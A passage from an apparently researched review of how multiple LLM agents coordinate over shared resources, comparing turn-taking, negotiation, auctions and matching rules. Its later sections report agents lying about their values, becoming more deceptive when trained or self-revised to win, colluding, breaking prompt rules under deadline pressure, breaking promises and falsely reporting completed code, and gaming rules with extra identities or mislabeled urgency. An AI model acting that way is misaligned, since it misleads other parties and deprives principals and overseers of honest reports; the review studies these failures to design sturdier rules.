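On contradictory requests, taking turns used about 2.2 units of tokens per success, compared with more than 7 for either form of ordinary conversation. Six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools showed the same pattern, with an average success rate of 60% for taking turns and 24% to 27% for talking. The gap was much smaller on complementary requests.

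Agents usually wrote to each other before editing, but many messages came too late to help. Agents read fewer than a quarter of them before making their first edit and never read about a third. Telling both agents about both requests raised the success rate to that of taking turns, but used more than twice as many tokens when the requests were contradictory. In 85% of those conversations, the agents put one of them in charge of the disputed code. Those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others.

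These figures don't measure the main drawback of a fixed order, which is delay. Agent B cannot start until agent A has finished, and in a team of 100 the last agent might have to wait for 99 others. Mediratta and colleagues therefore consider turn-taking impractical for large teams. B also largely overwrote A's work in 23% of handovers on contradictory tasks. Giving both agents a second turn raised the token cost to 1.88 without improving the results.

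In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with older models. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing both jobs. Messages greatly reduced merge conflicts but didn't make the agents more successful, since code that merges cleanly can still be wrong.

Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, tested a way for agents to coordinate without messages or locks. Up to five agents wrote in a shared document that merged simultaneous edits automatically. To claim part of the work, an agent wrote its name next to it, waited 50 milliseconds and checked that its name was still there. In 600 runs on six small programming tasks, no merge failed, but a preliminary inspection found duplicate declarations and other contradictions in 5% to 10% of the runs examined.

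The parallel agents ranged from 21.1% faster than agents working in sequence on a noughts-and-crosses game to 39.4% slower on an animated display of algorithms. On the three tasks where they were slower, they also wrote 82% to 189% more code, so coordination was not necessarily what slowed them down. Pugachev did not test file locks, so the results can't show whether watching a shared document is faster than locking it.

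### When a group has to set priorities

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with a coordinator, a single agent that received everyone's requests. One of their four settings closely resembles the test machine. Four users each wanted a bug fix merged before a release deadline, but their agents shared one or two machines for running tests and could not finish in time to merge every fix. The scores are percentages of the value that the best possible plan would have achieved:

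| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate agents that could talk** | 81% | 78% |
| **Coordinator** | 92% | 93% |
| **Separate agents with a lead and a given priority order** | 97% | 97% |

The agents that only talked merged the more valuable of two fixes first just 19% to 49% of the time. In the most successful groups, every agent received the release manager's priority order, and a lead agent dropped the fix at the bottom of the list. Opus 5 did about as well without the lead. This supports fixed rules, but the priority order already contained the information that negotiation is supposed to reveal. In the 10-or-4 example, having that information would yield nearly 8.5 instead of 7. The result also comes from only three scenarios, with five runs of each for the groups that had a lead.

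In another setting, 4 to 16 agents working for researchers shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. Opus 5 agents that could not talk achieved 7% of the best possible value. Talking raised this to 30%, and the coordinator reached 64%. In larger groups, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

Agents sometimes did worse when they could talk. In a simulated clinic where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% with them. All the agents could read shared patient notes, so they had another way to learn what they needed. The simplest explanation for the drop is that the messages distracted them, but the experiment does not establish this.

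A fixed rule can also make conversation more useful. In a third setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and an agent often placed the order before receiving a colleague's message. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then met the user's request in 73.1% of these cases, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun without the rule.

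Running the 74 scenarios once took 5.4 billion tokens across all arrangements. The talking Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion of those, more than all the other arrangements combined.

### Averages and priority orders outside software

The power-grid experiment is less favourable to fixed procedures than the coding tests. In the trial that Poudel and colleagues describe step by step, only the deterministic procedure failed to reach consensus. Over all 20 trials, however, the average outcomes were fairly similar. The table scores them from 0, the worst result for an agent, to 1, the best:

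| | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct negotiation** | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| **Mediator** | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| **Deterministic procedure** | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| **Average of the opening proposals** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The extra rounds gained the agents up to 0.17 each over averaging their opening proposals, which takes no further rounds. The deterministic procedure is a weighted average rather than a priority order, and the language models still have to make a new proposal in every round, so it lacks the main advantage of a fixed rule, a quick decision. A priority order would have decided at once, but the two agents had opposite preferences in that hour, so one would have got its best result and the other its worst.

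Moraes, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments*, did test a true priority order. Two simulated robots shared a space of four by four metres, and robot 1 always went first. This succeeded in 33.3% of trials, compared with 100% for a method that took account of loads, obstacles and predicted collisions. But the overall figures hide a simple pattern:

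| | Fixed priority | Method that uses the situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow aisle, one robot loaded** | 0% | 100% |
| **Intersection** | 100% | 100% |
| **Blocked path** | 0% | 100% |

At the intersection, both methods took 21.4 seconds. The fixed-priority robots failed on the blocked path because they had no instructions to take the detour it required, so their failure is little evidence about which robot should go first. The successful method used a more detailed rule, which for instance let a loaded robot go first, and it didn't involve negotiation either.

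The robot study by Sinishaw and colleagues gives a better estimate of how much a blind order hurts performance, because both methods started from the same preferences. In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from the goal both robots want and 5 from another, while robot 2 is 4 steps from the shared goal and 8 from the other. If the lower-numbered robot wins, the team needs 8 steps to finish. If robot 2 gets the shared goal, the team needs only 5. Across seven models, letting the robots judge for themselves, without negotiating, saved between 0.28 and 2.76 steps on average, or about 2% to 15% of the total time, and cut failed trials from 37 to 9.

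### Finding the break-even point

An experiment could measure the break-even point by giving agents private values for using a test machine and varying the gap between high and low values. It should compare a blind priority order, open negotiation with a limit on turns, and a rule under which each agent reports its value once and the highest report wins. If the agents are honest, this last rule achieves the full 8.5 in the 10-or-4 example with only two short messages. Longer negotiation would then be justified only if it produced trades that agents cannot express in a single number, such as an early slot tonight in exchange for a late one tomorrow.

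The experiment should subtract the cost of tokens and delays from the value of the completed work. In *SCARCE*, negotiation time does not count towards the agents' deadlines, because some agents treated it as a "negotiation tax" and avoided taking part. That makes sense for studying how agents bargain, but it leaves out the delays that matter here. Two minutes of talk waste two minutes of machine time if the machine is idle, but none if an earlier test is still running.

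Researchers also need to record how often agents clash in ordinary work. Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that required coordination, so their results can't be used to estimate that rate. If only one task in fifty leads to a conflict, agents that talk before every task hold fifty conversations for each dispute they settle. With values of 10 or 4, talking would be worthwhile only if each conversation lowered the payoff by less than 0.03.

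## Which approach is harder to manipulate?

In the 10-or-4 example, truthful negotiation raised the average value of a turn on the test machine from 7 to at most 8.5. But if claims carry no payment or penalty and the higher one wins, an agent whose run is worth 4 gains 2 on average by claiming 10, whether the other agent is honest or always claims 10. Once both always claim 10, a coin toss decides every conflict and the average falls back to 7. If negotiating uses up 0.5, the agents end up with 6.5, less than the 7 they would get under a blind priority order.

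An honest agent does especially badly against a dishonest one. If A always tells the truth and B always claims 10, A can expect 2.5 per conflict and B 5.25. A coin toss without any claims would give each 3.5.

### A price for going first

Payments can remove the reason to lie. In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, each agent submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid therefore affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

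Suppose a run is worth 10 to A. If B bids less than 10, A wants to win and pay B's bid, and a bid of 10 wins. If B bids more than 10, A would have to pay more than the run is worth to win, and a bid of 10 loses. A therefore can't do better than bidding its true value, whatever B bids. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof because no agent can gain by misreporting what it wants.

In the 10-or-4 example, the auction always gives the machine to an agent with the higher value, so it achieves the full 8.5. An agent with a value of 4 gains nothing by bidding 10. If the other agent bids 4, the liar pays 4 for a run worth 4. If the other agent bids 10, the liar wins half the time and loses 6 each time it wins.

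The winner pays 5.5 on average. If the losing agent received this money, an agent with a value of 4 that expected its rival to bid 10 would bid 9 to drive up the price. The operator therefore has to collect the payments, and can return them only in ways that don't depend on the bids.

The auction also assumes that agents can afford to bid what a run is worth to them. If a run is worth 10 to A but A has only 3 credits left, B wins with a bid of 4, and the machine does the less valuable job. Credits must also have some other use. If they expire at midnight, an agent with 20 left loses nothing by bidding all 20 on the last slot, however little it needs the machine. The auction doesn't protect against collusion either. If the run is worth 10 to both agents, B can agree to bid nothing so that A pays nothing, and they can share the savings later.

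### Selling a place in the queue

Nobody owns the slot before the auction. The problem is harder if a default order gives A the first turn and B has to buy it from A, as in the approach that combines a fixed default with negotiation. The earlier examples assumed that each agent knew what the turn was worth to both. If they don't, A has a reason to overstate how much it values the turn, and B to understate how much it does.

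Suppose A can sell a slot to B, and its value to each of them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a procedure in 1983 in which A and B name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if B's bid is at least as high as A's asking price. In one equilibrium, A asks for two-thirds of its value plus 2.5, and B bids two-thirds of its value plus 0.83. If the slot is worth 4 to A and 6 to B, A asks for 5.17, B bids 4.83, and they miss a trade that would have gained them 2 in total. They trade only if the slot is worth at least 2.5 more to B than to A. This happens in 28% of cases, while a trade would be worthwhile in half. They still realise 84% of the possible gains because the trades they miss are the less valuable ones.

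A cleverer procedure would not eliminate the loss. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can meet all of these demands:

- The agents trade whenever the slot is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and never otherwise.
- Each agent does best to follow the procedure honestly if the other does.
- Neither agent expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to add money.

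*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as a reason why even strong bargaining agents leave some gains unrealised. The theorem covers free conversation as well as formal offers, because a program could take the agents' true values and play the strategies they would have used in conversation. If a conversation met all four demands, a procedure in which agents report their values honestly would meet them too, and the theorem rules that out.

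As in a second-price auction, for neither agent to have a reason to misstate its value, B must pay what the slot is worth to A, and A must receive what it is worth to B. If the slot is worth 4 to A and 6 to B, B pays 4 and A receives 6, so someone else has to contribute 2. Entry fees could cover the shortfall, but an agent that is unlikely to trade would then refuse to take part.

The theorem applies only if the two values are independent, each varies continuously over a range, and the ranges overlap. Some conflicts between agents don't meet these conditions. The 10-or-4 example has only two possible values, and a fixed price of 7 would produce every worthwhile trade and no others. A fixed price also works if B's value is always above 5 and A's is always below it. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss. In the example with values from 0 to 10, the best possible procedure achieves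 84%, and an agent may prefer that to an order that allows no trades.

### Rules that take reports

Fixed rules that use agents' reports have a similar limit. Suppose five agents vote on which job the machine should run first, with alphabetical order to settle ties. Two want X and two want Y. The fifth ranks Z first, Y second and X last. If everyone votes honestly, X and Y tie and X wins. The fifth agent does better by voting for Y, which then wins three votes to two.

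Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that this flaw extends beyond simple voting. If a rule selects one outcome without random choice, at least three outcomes can win, and agents may rank the outcomes in any order, then either some agent can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking or one particular agent always gets its favourite outcome. In principle, a robot could gain by misreporting in the vote that GameChat uses for groups, although GameChat's robots described their errands truthfully.

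Designers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by breaking one of its assumptions. The second-price auction does this by using payments and assuming that every agent would rather pay less. If agents sharing a machine care only about their own slots, as they often do, a priority order works well. The first agent takes its favourite slot, the next takes its favourite of those left, and so on. No agent can gain by choosing a slot it likes less, because its choice doesn't affect which slots are available to it. This makes the rule strategy-proof, but it may give the best slot to an agent that barely prefers it.

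### Gaming a rule that takes no reports

A blind rule gives agents nothing to lie about, but they can still change whatever the rule uses to decide. Under "first come, first served", an agent that needs the machine for ten minutes can take the lock thirty minutes before it is ready. If every agent does this, the machine works for only ten minutes in every forty, and the queue grows, which gives agents a reason to take the lock even earlier. Rules based on age have the same weakness. Under wait-die, an agent could open a transaction in the morning and leave it idle so that it has an old timestamp when it needs one in the afternoon.

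A lottery rewards agents that split into several identities. If A and B each hold one ticket, A wins half the time, but if A registers as three agents, it wins three-quarters of the time. This can happen without intent to cheat, since many agents start helpers of their own. A second-price auction for a single slot is safer in this respect, because an agent's extra bids can't help it win and may raise the price it pays.

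Task classes reintroduce false claims because agents can mislabel their jobs. Suppose "emergency" jobs go first and 1% of jobs are real emergencies. If agents label one in ten of the other jobs as emergencies, only about 9% of the jobs in the emergency class belong there. Designers can let a human or a trusted program assign the class, as Dresner and Stone proposed with cryptographic keys for ambulances. They can also check some claims and punish false ones. In the 10-or-4 example, a false claim against an honest agent gains the liar 2. If the runtime checks one claim in ten, the penalty must be at least 20 to offset that gain.

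Negotiation doesn't prevent these tricks, since an agent can enter three copies of itself in a negotiation as easily as in a lottery. But a runtime can often detect them. It can measure how long a lock sits idle, let leases expire when no tests are running, and count identities by principal, but it has no comparable way to check how much a run is worth to an agent.

### Matching rules against free negotiation

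*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation with five fixed rules. Five language-model agents each had to find a partner among five others. The two groups acted as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. The experiment used five sets of preferences, and the agents ran on either GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each combination had 100 trials.

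In one form of negotiation, the program paired agents at random in each round. In the other, job seekers chose whom to approach. They could talk or formally apply, and companies could accept or reject applications. The trial lasted at most thirty rounds. Under the fixed rules, each job seeker submitted one ranking of the companies, and a program determined the matches.

A matching is stable if no job seeker and company would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. It is efficient, in the sense used for these rules, if no job seeker could do better without another doing worse. The best fixed rule for each goal did much better than random pairing and usually better than free choice of partners:

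| | Stable | Efficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Negotiation, random pairing** | at most 60% | at most 46% |
| **Negotiation, free choice of partner** | mostly below 70% | mostly below 70% |
| **Best rule for that goal** | at least 86% | at least 99% |

Negotiation with a free choice of partner sometimes worked very well, producing stable matches in 99% or 100% of trials in three of the thirty set-ups. With one set of preferences, GPT-5.2 reached efficient matches in 84% to 93% of trials.

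These figures don't show that manipulation caused negotiation to fail. All the agents knew everyone's preferences, so they had little to lie about, and the negotiators may simply have failed to coordinate. The evidence on manipulation comes from the fixed rules, where Hoshino and colleagues could compare each submitted ranking with the agent's true one:

| Rule | How it works | Strategy-proof? | Truthful rankings |
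|---|---|---|---|
| **Random serial dictatorship** | job seekers choose in random order | yes | 99–100% |
| **Deferred acceptance** | companies hold their best applicant so far and may switch later | yes | mostly close to 100% |
| **Top trading cycles** | job seekers trade their priorities at companies | yes | mostly 70–90% with Gemini |
| **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance** | drops claims that block others without helping the claimant | no | 87% on average where lying could pay |
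| **Boston rule** | companies' acceptances are final at once | no | by far the lowest |

Agents lied most under the Boston rule, where it is also easiest to lie successfully. If a job seeker's first choice rejects it, its second choice may already have accepted someone else, so it is often safer to list the second choice first. Agents that did this often got better partners. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, lying often left agents worse off.

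But agents were not always more truthful under strategy-proof rules. Gemini was generally more truthful under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which is not strategy-proof, than under top trading cycles, which is. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some agents apparently misunderstood the more complicated rules or tried to be too clever. A designer who wants honest reports should therefore choose a rule that is both strategy-proof and easy for agents to understand.

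Agents lied less than human subjects did in an earlier experiment. In the two sets of preferences where lying could benefit an agent under the efficiency-adjusted rule, agents were truthful 95% of the time under ordinary deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for people. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, the figures were 87% and about 70%. The agents may have recognised the rules from their training data, since some named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. They might be less truthful under a rule that a company invented for its own test machines.

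### Misleading messages that gain little

Bargaining agents seem much less honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of the same model bargained over groceries such as rice and soap. Each agent had a price limit. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and named a price, and they traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price. Sometimes one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only the range containing its opponent's limit.

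Another language model scored the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies and 1 means misleading but technically true statements. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one trial, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 for rice called $1.95 a fair price. The uninformed agents scored between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, which puts them between evaluating claims critically and tending to trust them.

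Yet the informed agents did worse than the ones they misled. With every model, the uninformed side got between 58% and 70% of the gains from trade. In about two-thirds of trials, it unknowingly opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit. The informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a good deal was available. With GPT-5.2, removing the messages halved the uninformed buyer's advantage but hardly changed the uninformed seller's, so much of the advantage came from the prices themselves. The buyer's limit was always higher than the seller's in this experiment, so trades could not fail for the reason Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. At least 97.5% of the talks ended in a deal.

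*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness when agents negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. In some trials, an agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Its reasoning showed that it understood the list, but it often conceded what the other side wanted without getting anything important in return. Giving the seller this list lowered the seller's own result from 0.45 to 0.40 and raised the buyer's from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal). Requiring both agents to plan an explicit trade before each offer did not make the deals more efficient.

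The final price in these talks depended much more on the first price either agent named than on how much the agents cared about price. An agent could therefore gain by opening with an extreme number, and a rule against lying would not prevent this because the agent would not have to say anything false.

### How dishonesty varies with the task

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in six settings, one of which closely resembles a system where agents can claim urgency without penalty. In that setting, two copies of a model share 100 tokens. After three rounds of discussion, each states how much it values the tokens, and the program divides them in proportion to the stated values. In one published transcript, the true values were 1 and 80, so honest statements would have given the first agent about one token. That agent, a copy of Claude Opus 4.7,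 suggested that both state the same number, then stated 80 and got half the tokens.

Claude lied in 12% of cases overall and usually exaggerated only a little. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lied, they almost always overstated their value by more than 200, and some agents claimed values as high as a trillion. No agent could keep winning this way, because each exaggeration gives the other agent a reason to claim even more.

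A penalty for lying worked well if the models took it into account. When the penalty was larger than any possible gain from lying, the five models that reasoned before answering almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, the only one that did not reason, lied about as often as before. In this game, every model also lied less than 5% of the time when the prompt said that honesty was required. But a principal who wants to win has no reason to include that instruction, whereas a runtime can apply a penalty to every agent.

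A model's honesty in one setting barely predicted its honesty in another. The average correlation between the models' rankings in different settings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling products. To find out whether agents will lie about urgency, an operator therefore has to test them on conflicts over the machine.

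### When agents learn what pays

These results support a fairly reassuring view of manipulation, that agents may mislead each other but bargain too poorly to gain much from it. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in small OpenAI models, which largely ignored whether their bargaining position was strong or weak. One of them, o4-mini, invented an alternative offer in 7% of its negotiations, compared with 3% for people, but the models still tended to settle at one end of the possible price range.

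But stronger models can exploit weaker ones. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025, pairing every model with every other as both buyer and seller. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it got 77% of the gains from trade, compared with 50% to 73% for the others. It also closed the most deals. In some trials no price could suit both sides, so the agents should have walked away. When o3 was the buyer in these trials, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time.

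This conflicts less with *Used Car Salesbots?* than it may seem, because each model there bargained against a copy of itself, so neither side was more skilled. The agents in the tournament also received expert advice on how to bargain. The two experiments suggest that knowing the other side's limit may not help an agent much, but being a better bargainer does. A principal who can afford only a weak model would therefore have reason to prefer a rule under which the agent submits a single number.

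Training for profit also made agents less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with a reward that depended only on its share of the gains. When it was the buyer and knew the seller's limit, it lowered the price by 45% of the available gains, and its honesty score fell by 0.35 points. When it was the seller, it raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. With one method, the average price was higher than the buyer's limit, so buyers typically lost money. When the model trained in both roles against itself, the agents reached fewer deals and total gains fell.

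In the test where the trained buyer knew the seller's limit, removing the buyer's messages eliminated almost all of its effect on the price. The trained seller relied on aggressive offers and closed very few deals without messages. An operator could therefore block some manipulation by allowing only numerical offers, but then the agents couldn't explain an urgent need or propose an unusual trade.

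Selection can have a similar effect without any change to the model. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents compete for contracts across 50 scenarios. After each session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The prompts in the results below said nothing about deception:

| | Bids won, before → after | Turns with deceptive claims, before → after |
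|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |

Whether deception caused the extra wins is less clear, since the agents may also have learned to write better bids. Agents required to revise their instructions honestly could also win very often, and Gemini won every bid that way. But honest strategies transferred less well to new contracts. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won every bid with a deceptive strategy and 67% with an honest one. The agents revised their instructions only once, and one older model, GPT-4o, both chose the winners and judged what counted as deception.

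The reassuring reply therefore applies mainly to agents that nobody has optimised to win. Companies that deploy negotiating agents will probably keep the prompts and models that get the best terms, even if none of them wants its agents to lie. Under a strategy-proof rule, an agent can't gain by misreporting on its own, so this selection wouldn't favour misreporting, although agents might still learn to collude or create extra identities.

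### Testing agents trained to win

None of these experiments compares the main procedures on the same conflicts. The experiment proposed for finding the break-even point could do this if researchers added a second-price auction to its blind priority order, free claims and open negotiation. They should test the agents as released, then train each agent to maximize its own payoff under each procedure and test again. If the auction still achieved close to 8.5 in the 10-or-4 example and negotiation fell below 7, the case for a strategy-proof rule would be strong. If trained negotiators stayed well above 7 after costs, fears about manipulation would look exaggerated.

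The experiment should let agents take locks early, start copies of themselves and label their own tasks, or the blind order will look safer than it is. Some auctions should leave urgent agents short of credits. At least one strategy-proof rule should be new, so that agents can't recognise it from a textbook. Strong models should face weak ones, and the results should show each agent's payoff as well as the total, because an average of 8.5 could still leave the weaker agent's principal with almost nothing.

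## Do agents keep to the rules and agreements they are given?

A second-price auction removes the reason to lie only if the winner actually pays, and a priority order works only if the second agent waits its turn. If the runtime controls the machine, it can guarantee both. Otherwise, the designer has to rely on the agents, and an agent that makes a deal has to rely on the other side. For the test machine, there are four cases:

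| | The runtime puts it into effect | It depends on the agents |
|---|---|---|
| **The designer's rule** | Enforced rule: the runtime rejects B's commands until A has finished | Stated rule: B's prompt includes "wait until A has finished" |
| **The agents' agreement** | Binding deal: the runtime moves B to the front and transfers its credits to A | Promise: A writes that B can go first next time |

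The proofs for locks and resource ordering hold only if the agents follow the rules or the runtime enforces them. Cursor's runtime did not enforce the locks.

### Rules that exist only in a prompt

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls stated rules "Pretty Please" prompts, because they can guide a language model but guarantee nothing. Their effectiveness varies widely. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), an employee pressed models to break a rule, for example by citing a deadline or claiming a manager's permission. Time pressure alone could make models break rules they otherwise followed reliably. Even under the strongest instruction to resist such pressure, only Qwen 3.5 always followed the rule. The other eleven models followed it at most 45% of the time, and three of them never did. Agents that share a test machine usually have deadlines, so they would often face this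 kind of pressure to break a stated rule about waiting.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a stated rule with one backed by penalties. Two simulated companies, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. They could raise their profits by dividing the market, with each company specialising in one good. The researchers scored the signs of collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) in 90 runs under each condition:

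| | Average score | Runs with strong or severe signs |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 3.10 | 71% |
| **Ban on collusion in the prompt** | 3.02 | 69% |
| **Monitoring, warnings and fines** | 1.82 | 24% |

The ban had no reliable effect. In the third condition, a program checked the companies' output and could take 35% to 100% of a round's profit or suspend a company. It never changed the agents' decisions directly, but it checked for some of the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid those patterns. The agents also received regular notices about their status, which may have helped.

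*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) is more sceptical about penalties. In its simulated society, the agents' behaviour depended more on their prompts and profiles than on the consequences of their actions, and deterrence could not replace prevention. It recommends blocking forbidden actions at the point where agents interact, and using deterrence only for actions that cannot be blocked in advance. The market experiment fits this advice, since no single production figure proves collusion, so a program cannot prevent it by rejecting individual figures. On a test machine, the runtime can reject a command from an agent whose turn has not come, so the operator has little reason to rely on fines.

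### Promises and binding deals

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared agents' agreements with and without enforcement. Two copies of a model had to cross a small board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. Of these two colours, one player started with only red chips and the other with only blue. The player with red chips could therefore promise to use one for its partner's next red square if the partner later used a blue chip for it in return. Each agent scored 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip it had left, so an agent that had already received help could gain by keeping its chips instead of helping in return.

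On average, agents failed to make 32% of the promised payments when they fell due. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small open-weight model. Not all of these failures were deliberate, since an agent could also run out of the right chips.

In another version, the agents could agree before the game which squares each would pay for. A program then made the payments, and an agent that could not pay scored zero. These binding deals raised the average total score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, the weaker player's score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

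The wording of the deal also mattered. In a third version, the agreement remained an ordinary conversation, and a separate language model reread the conversation at each turn to decide whether the deal covered the move. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the automatic contract and 46% with the conversational one. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the agents needed help with four. Agents with the conversational contract made only half as many of the extra trades they needed as those with the automatic one, usually because they thought the contract was enough. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, none from 2026, and paired each only with itself.

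*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent could never have kept because it lacks the necessary tools or access. For example, an agent might promise to free the test machine at noon but have no way to act then.

Agents also make mistakes about who can cancel a promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models, and models that reasoned before responding, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. If agent A promised B the next turn, a third agent might be able to cancel B's turn with a single message. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. The proposed remedy is a rule that only the party owed something can release the promise, and a ledger of what each agent still owes.

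### Coding agents that talk and still fail

Agents also break promises when they have no reason to. CooperBench tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent has to add a different feature to the same program and sees only the description of its own. The features are compatible, but the reference solutions conflict in 77% of tasks. The agents work on separate copies of the code, can message each other at any time and can take up to 100 actions each. A pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. Pairs succeeded about half as often as a single agent doing both jobs.

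Khatua and colleagues found that agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Early planning helped them avoid merge conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs that began with a message about plans, compared with 51.5% of the others. But the agents often agreed on where to edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values to use.

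To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents did not exchange the information they needed, for example because one never answered a direct question.

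In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner could not have noticed earlier because it had no access to the first agent's copy. The 32% is a share of failed runs, so unlike DPBench's figures for announced moves, it doesn't show how often agents fail to do what they said they would.

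Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents make commitments their partners can check. For example, an agent could paste the exact first line of a function it is adding, agree on where the code will go, and test the combined code before reporting success. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* also suggests contract-like agreements with signatures. Such commitments would become binding if the runtime blocked merges until the code met the agreed terms.

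The problem persisted with a newer model, at least in the original set-up. *Relic* (2026) reports that one Claude Opus 4.6 agent working alone completed 26 of 47 pairs of features, while two agents in the original set-up completed 13. Two agents in Relic's own set-up, which has no fixed leader, completed 28. The set-up therefore made a large difference with the same model, although 28 is too close to 26 to show that two agents are better than one.

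Better models may still help once agents have the right information. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether agents adapt to a change that another agent is making. Agents that weren't told about the change all failed, whatever the model. When agents were given a plan that described the change, frontier models always adapted and a small model adapted 60% of the time.

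Some agents seem able to follow their instructions but unwilling to do so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had instructions to maximise their group's revenue, but several widely used models withheld information they could have shared without any loss to themselves. A small bonus for sharing helped these models, while step-by-step protocols helped models that had trouble with the task itself.

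### Five agents and one machine

In *SCARCE*, five agents with separate goals compete for one machine. Each has to rebuild a program using only a runnable copy and the program's documentation, so it needs machine time even to learn what the program does. In the basic set-up, each agent has 1,000 credits and 25 minutes per task, and works on up to four tasks in a row. After each task, each agent receives a report on its work and its negotiating strategy.

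Each of the five is really a pair of agents, a solver that writes the code and a negotiator that obtains machine time. A turn on the machine comes about as follows:

1. The solver requests a certain number of seconds, up to 300.
2. The negotiator declares which place in the queue it wants, for how long, and how many credits it bids.
3. It gives the others its reasons.
4. It can send private messages to other negotiators, who may reply or ignore them.
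5. Every negotiator casts a ballot that ranks all the candidates.
6. A scheduler turns the ballots into a queue. Each agent pays its own bid when its turn starts, whatever its place.

The system enforces some of the rules. It rejects commands sent out of turn, ends every turn within 300 seconds and collects the bids. Two other rules exist only in the prompts: negotiators should rank candidates mainly by price, and they must not reveal how much time or how many credits they have left.

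The agents did not always follow these rules. In one round, a GLM-5.2 agent with the highest bid, 300, gave first place to an agent that had bid 250 and would otherwise have run out of time. The prompt allowed this, because it described price only as the main signal. The prompt allowed no exceptions to its secrecy rule, but agents told each other their deadlines anyway. One group of Kimi K3 agents used the deadlines to break ties.

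The researchers defined 21 types of behaviour and used them to analyse eight models and more than 1,500 trajectories. The table shows how often some of these types appeared, as a percentage of the negotiation rounds in the first task:

| | Trading favours | Protecting a reputation | Forming a coalition | Excluding a rival | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 19 | 30 | 14 | 2 | 44 |
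| **Kimi K3** | 13 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 32 |
| **GLM-5.3** | 18 | 6 | 27 | 0 | 26 |
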